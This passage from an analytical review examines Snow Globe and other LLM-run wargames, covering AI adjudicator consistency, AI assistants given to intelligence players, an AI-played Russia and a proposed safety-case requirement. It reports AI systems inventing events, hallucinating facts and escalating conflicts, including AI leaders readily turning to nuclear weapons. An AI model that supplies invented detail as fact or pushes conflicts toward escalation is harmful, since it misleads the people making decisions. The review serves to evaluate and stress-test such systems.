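If Snow Globe behaves similarly, a count such as 14 wars in 20 runs may be much steadier than a conclusion drawn from one run. Epstein found that one of the exercise's published conclusions, based on 190 rulings, held in the first run of every adjudicator, while another, based on 15, changed each time a judge ruled again. In the Azuristan experiment, a single ruling determined whether a run ended in war or peace.

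Nobody has measured how consistent Snow Globe's control is, and it may differ a lot from these judges because it writes a story instead of setting odds. Epstein's results come from one scenario and measure only consistency, so a judge that gave the same wrong answer every time would get a perfect score. Epstein had no human rulings for comparison, but plans to have two wargamers rule on forty of the actions without seeing the AI's decisions. Epstein founded The Long Game Project, the consultancy that designed the exercise, and discloses that it could profit from wider use of these methods.

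### Treating the adjudicator as a player

Human referees often have no correct answer to consult either. Stephen Downes-Martin, a professor at the US Naval War College, made this point in conference notes, *Adjudication* (2011). The referee of a conventional fight can draw on physics and long experience of small battles. But nobody has experience of, say, an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, so the referee of that game knows no more than the players. The referee still decides how the world works and what each side learns about it. In a 2013 article, also titled *Adjudication*, Downes-Martin partly blames unreliable games on the mistaken belief that adjudicators are "impartial controllers instead of dominant players".

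That description fits Snow Globe's control well. It invented the defections in Tyriana, which arguably helped Azuristan more in one month than the president did. Using the same language model to write both the plans and the results adds another risk. If the model wrongly predicts that sanctions change a government's mind within weeks, the president will threaten sanctions, control will decide that they work, and nobody in the game will object.

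Downes-Martin recommends analysing referees' decisions in the same way as players', and paying more attention to why people made their decisions than to the decisions themselves. An AI referee makes this easier in one way, because it can rule on the same plans a hundred times with no memory of its earlier answers, which no human umpire can do.

Referees can also record a reason for each ruling, so that others can challenge it later. Before Snow Globe added the Tyrianan leaders' defection to the history, for example, it could require control to explain why they defected. A panel of referees is another option, but it can't take the median of several stories, so its members would first have to agree on a list of outcomes and estimate the odds of each. Epstein's results also suggest that a panel's disagreements and reported confidence may do little to reveal its mistakes. The amount of disagreement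 among the four models did not predict which results would differ from the rulebook's, and in 1,511 rulings no model reported low enough confidence to count as unsure.

Clearer rules may also help. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) reports that AI playing a wargame without people produced a coherent story but made critical procedural errors. In a later test with human players, the centre put the rules into a structured format and reported that the AI followed them significantly better, but it gave no figures.

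A person can also take over as control in Snow Globe. Someone accountable then decides the results, but they have to write every outcome, which makes sixty runs impractical.

The US Army War College has tried a compromise in a classroom exercise called Pacific Strategy, which three of its staff described in the college's journal, War Room, in September 2025. Over three days, student teams plan for both sides of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Instructors discuss the main results of each turn and use a language model to find where the teams' written plans conflict and to recommend an outcome. When the plans lead to large-scale combat, the instructors decide who wins and use the model to estimate the losses. In one turn, the model's output described a failed landing in southern Taiwan in which China lost about 70% of two amphibious brigades.

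The model also writes the timeline and the intelligence reports that students receive. It sometimes hallucinates, so instructors edit its work before the students see it. The staff also changed some outcomes, for example to make students commit resources to recovering a disabled ship. This suits an exercise for practising planning, but it would ruin an experiment on what causes wars. The staff called the results "universally positive", but they were judging their own exercise and published no measurements.

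## People playing with AI, and the use of such games in decisions

At the War College, only the instructors used the language model. Snow Globe can also give each player an AI assistant to consult before deciding. IQT Labs and a CIA team tried this in a small play-test and then, in April 2025, in a game with six players.

### A seat and a staff

To join a game, a person opens a web page and enters the ID number that the program displayed when the game started. Hogan and Brennen mainly envisioned a person either playing against an AI opponent or leading a staff of AI assistants. In their 2024 design, the staff was an ordinary Snow Globe team with AI members and a human leader. The assistants could have different personas or run on different models.

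In the later format, the designer lists the assistants in the game's set-up file, along with a goal for each. In the ready-made example, a person plays the president of Azuristan against an AI premier of Crimsonia who is willing to start a war. The president has three assistants:

| Assistant | Goal |
|---|---|
| Political | Keep Azuristan stable and, if possible, help the president's political future |
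| Economic | Build a strong economy, with free trade and good conditions for business |
| Military | Maintain and demonstrate military strength, and pursue conflict if it serves Azuristan |

None of the three assistants in the example has the goal of avoiding war, although the file includes the dovish goal from the sixty-run experiment. The economic assistant might still oppose a war because it would hurt trade. Even so, whoever writes the goals has a lot of influence over which arguments the president hears. IQT Labs warns that more than a handful of assistants becomes unwieldy. AI players can't have assistants, so the premier decides alone.

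### From the play-test to the April game

The CIA's Digital Futures team, part of its Directorate of Digital Innovation, designed the April game jointly with IQT. Brennan and colleagues, from both organisations, report that the play-test ran on a local copy of Mistral 7B. The model's knowledge ended in 2022, but several players asked it about current events, as if it were a search engine. Some became frustrated when it couldn't answer, which affected their view of the whole game. Brennan and colleagues suspect that these players expected such answers because they had used ChatGPT.

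The team had also asked players beforehand what they wanted from an assistant and written personalised personas, but the assistants turned out surprisingly alike. Brennan and colleagues think both the survey and the personas needed improvement, and that people may not know what they want from a new tool until they see what it can do.

The model itself may have contributed. In testing, Mistral 7B often leaned towards negotiation even when this didn't fit its persona. GPT-3.5, a larger model, did so less. If a model has this tendency, a player who consults a hawkish assistant and a dovish one might hear both argue for talks. This is a drawback for an intelligence agency, which may need a small local model to protect its secrets.

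For the April game, the team switched to the much larger GPT-4o, wrote a user guide with sample prompts, and let players choose from six ready-made personas. The Pacifist preferred the least aggressive course of action, and the Aggressor preferred the most aggressive. The Tactician focused on immediate problems, and the Strategist focused on long-term ones. The other two were Detail Oriented and Big Picture. Because the team made all these changes at once, it's impossible to tell from this game which of them helped.

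The six players worked with their assistants and each other to respond to a geopolitical scenario with invented country names. They used the assistants to understand the situation, look up facts, explain concepts, compare courses of action, organise information and draft recommendations. When a player asked the Aggressor for military options, it produced a detailed list. When someone asked the Tactician about Ukraine, it focused on Ukraine's immediate role but also covered the long term.

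### What four survey answers can show

Brennan and colleagues report the survey afterwards as fractions and an average. The number of people behind each figure can be worked out:

| Survey result | People |
|---|---|
| Average rating of 4.25 out of 5 | 17 points from 4 people |
| Everyone agreed that the assistant "seemed accurate" | 4 of 4 |
| Three-quarters said it helped them or their team achieve their goals | 3 of 4 |
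| Three-quarters said it suggested a course of action they hadn't considered | 3 of 4 |
| Half said it could handle ambiguous prompts, and the rest were neutral | 2 of 4 |

Three-quarters of six is not a whole number, so the fractions imply that only four of the six players responded. The average rating fits this, since whole-number ratings can average 4.25 among four people but not among five or six. If the other two players had found their assistants unhelpful, the share who were helped would fall from three-quarters to half.

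Also, no group played without AI. Colleagues who discuss a crisis together often give each other new ideas, so the survey doesn't show that the assistants contributed more than another person would have. The options that players hadn't thought of also weren't necessarily good.

The players had little basis for their impression that the assistants "seemed accurate." The assistants mixed real facts with details about invented countries, which nobody could look up. According to the chat logs, only one of the six players explicitly asked an assistant for its sources and reasoning.

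That player had much more experience of writing prompts than the others, varied the prompts more, and put more effort into refining the assistant's output. Brennan and colleagues take this as a sign that better digital skills will probably change how officers use AI. That's a reasonable guess, but it rests on one person, who may simply have been more sceptical than the others. Brennan and colleagues also don't say whether this player's recommendations were better, which an agency would want to know when deciding whether to pay for training.

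The finding about long answers is more convincing. Some responses ran to more than 1,000 words. The survey didn't ask whether length put players off, but their behaviour suggested that it did, even when the content was useful. Brennan and colleagues recommend giving people sample prompts that produce shorter answers. The April players already had a guide with sample prompts, though, so a word limit in the assistants' own instructions might work better.

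### Would the lessons carry over to real work?

Brennan and colleagues want to use such games to find out how intelligence officers should work with AI. They argue that this is largely an organisational problem, with no quick technical fix and no settled best practice. Agencies can't wait for best practice to emerge, because AI is changing quickly and the pressure to adopt it is strong. But trial and error on real intelligence work could do too much damage. A wargame lets officers experiment on unclassified material, where mistakes do no harm.

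The first step is believable, and the play-test supports it, since some of the frustration came from what people expected of the model. Such lessons probably carry over to work. Someone who skips a 1,000-word answer in a game will likely skip one at work too, where there is even less time to read. The article's definition of human-AI teaming came from GPT-4o, according to an endnote.

The second and third steps justify testing somewhere safe, but a wargame isn't the only safe place. Officers could work on old cases with known outcomes, half of them with an assistant and half without, and someone could score the results. Brennan and colleagues plan to add declassified data to later games, which would make such scoring possible.

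The last step is the weakest because people practise different habits when mistakes have no consequences. An officer loses nothing by accepting a false statement in a game, so play reveals little about how carefully the same officer would check a real report. Invented detail suits a fictional crisis, but it is among the worst things an assistant can supply for real analysis. Officers who get used to accepting it in a game could do the same in their real work, and the April game did not measure whether this happened.

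### An AI Russia against fifteen officers

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a test at George Mason University in November 2025, in which fifteen defence attachés and senior military representatives from twelve NATO countries played a wargame against a Russia played by ChatGPT. The game didn't use Snow Globe. The crisis began when Russia anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. On each of five turns, the humans had thirty minutes to agree on a response by majority.

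The model's prompt assigned weights to Russian institutions and gave Putin's regime the most. It also included a penalty for escalation based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and unrest at home. When Norway tried to inspect the platform, the AI sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way, protested at the UN, banned exports of Arctic crude oil, staged media footage and began deniable underwater operations. The allies then split over whether to keep pressing or show restraint.

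The attachés and four outside experts on Russia found much of this recognisable, but they also thought the AI was too rational. It never made a direct nuclear threat or tried a private approach between leaders. The AI leaders in Payne's games turned to nuclear weapons far more readily. The models and scenarios differed, but Wolfe thinks the escalation penalty probably encouraged caution here. If so, the people who wrote the prompt had partly decided in advance how dangerous Russia would be in the game.

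The AI also made factual mistakes. It based a "Scientific Safety Zone" on the 1974 SOLAS convention on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the convention doesn't provide for such zones. It also offered Poland better terms on liquefied natural gas, which Russia doesn't sell to Poland. A human gamemaster was checking the output for obvious errors, but both mistakes still got into the game. Players would have had a much harder time catching such errors in the April game, where the countries were invented.

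Players also struggled to work out what Russia wanted. The prompt required a short rationale but not the alternatives the AI had rejected, so the rationales mostly described what each move achieved. Wolfe recommends making the AI record those alternatives and commit at the start to an objective against which evaluators can judge its moves. Snow Globe's set-up file already requires a goal for each AI player, but its standard question covers only what the player would do.

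Wolfe concludes that the AI created the kind of difficult trade-offs that a human team playing Russia would have. But no human team played Russia for comparison, and Wolfe accepts that an AI adversary's accuracy is hard to validate. The game is stronger evidence that an AI opponent can give experienced officers something worth arguing about, which is enough for some kinds of training.

### A rehearsal that fed a playbook

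Exercises can inform a decision without any AI players. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, ran two in 2024, which it describes in *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. People from industry, the US government and international partners rehearsed their response to security incidents involving AI, to find out what information companies and governments should share and where their response plans fell short. CISA used the lessons in a playbook for handling such incidents together, and tested a draft in the second exercise with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

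CISA gives the exercises' aims but no measurements, so it's hard to say how much they improved the playbook. But the participants were the kind of people who would have to follow it, which a simulation like the chess-robot game can't offer. Snow Globe might be more useful before such an exercise, for drafting incidents and injects, because participants would notice a bad draft and could ignore it.

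### The demand for a safety case

*Position* (2026), by Matlin and Mark Riedl, argues that no wargame using language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. This is a documented argument, backed by evidence and open to inspection by outsiders, that a system is safe for a particular use. The paper's main reason is that in an open-ended game the model's text can determine both what the players attempt and what happens as a result. Ordinary benchmarks can't establish that this is safe, and finding some failures in a game doesn't show that there are no others.

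Matlin names five types of failure. Read plainly, the names mean roughly the following, and some of the failures do appear in Snow Globe's documented uses:

| Failure | Meaning | Snow Globe |
|---|---|---|
| Decision laundering | A game gives a decision authority that its evidence doesn't justify | No documented case |
| Adjudication opacity | Nobody can tell why the adjudicator ruled as it did | Yes: control gave no reason for the defections in Tyriana |
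| Role collapse | Roles that should be distinct blur together | Partly: the play-test's personalised assistants behaved alike |
| Escalation-through-adjudication | The adjudicator's account makes the conflict worse than the players' plans would | Possible in the sixty runs, but the published counts can't settle it |
| Failure of strategic imagination | The models miss moves that real people might make | Not tested against real opponents |

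Decision laundering is the hardest to detect from published documents, because it depends on how someone later uses a result. An official who already favours a tougher policy could cite "14 wars in 20 runs" without mentioning that control wrote every ending.

The blog flyingpenguin accuses Snow Globe of being a machine for producing propaganda and says the US government has used it to justify military action. The published documents don't support this. The blog calls the 496 historical crises training data, but IQT used them as a library of scenarios. The blog also treats the Pacifist and the Aggressor as audiences to target, when they were assistants that players chose for themselves. Repeated runs in Snow Globe show a range of outcomes, and no published part of the system measures whether a story persuades anyone.

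Two of the blog's points are valid. First, the developers openly treat the blending of fact and fiction as an advantage, which would be dangerous if the output circulated outside the game without a label. Second, publication in a CIA journal can make a method look established. The journal has a disclaimer that its articles don't represent official positions, but a reader who sees only a citation may not learn that the survey behind the article had four respondents.

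Matlin's rule seems right for a game that would help decide whether to send troops. It is probably too strict for a game that only gives planners a question to investigate by other means, because that investigation would check what the game suggested. Governments have also acted on human wargames without safety cases. Rautenbach, in *Play to prevent*, credits the 1983 game Proud Prophet with helping to shift policy. Human games can mislead too, but their players can at least disagree with one another.

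### The case for wider access

In CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, Benjamin Jensen, Yasir Atalan and Dan Tadross argue that too few people can use wargames. A typical analytical game for the US government costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, and a 2023 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, found barriers to accessing the games' data afterwards. Senior officials rarely have a day for a game, and Russians or Chinese with government connections are even harder to recruit. AI players would cost less and let designers run several short games instead of one that is "too big to fail".

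Their best argument is that AI would let designers easily write many different openings and see which results hold across them. Designers often begin with the worst case, such as a Chinese leadership already committed to war, and then every game ends in war. Snow Globe's crisis experiment would have benefited from varied openings, since all sixty runs began with the same declaration of independence.

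The claim that AI players can replace people who are hard to recruit is weaker. CSIS cites research in which synthetic data reflected the response patterns of different human groups, but the direct comparisons in wargames found large differences between models and people. Inexpensive games also make it easy to repeat a mistake. Tadross was head of federal delivery at Scale AI, an AI company, so he had a commercial interest in the government buying more AI.

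The two positions overlap. CSIS wants designers to keep an inventory of their prompts, label their data and record enough for others to repeat the game, and an auditor would need much the same material. Snow Globe suits this because its code is public and it saves a written history of each game. ARI, an American advocacy group, goes further and proposes a defence centre for crisis simulation, which would set standards for AI in wargames and measure whether the games are effective.

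Matlin thinks the proper use of open-ended wargames for now is to stress-test AI agents that could influence decisions. League and Dawson also want to know how such systems perform, because they expect officials to use them at every level of national security. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* adds that a model can affect a decision just by shaping the information that reaches the person making it.

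The April game came close to this kind of test because it gave AI assistants to people making decisions, but those people were mostly asked whether they were satisfied. In a stress test, the designers would try to make the partnership fail. They could plant a false but plausible statement in some of the assistants' answers, keep the true version in the players' briefing papers, and count how many players noticed before the statement reached their final recommendation.
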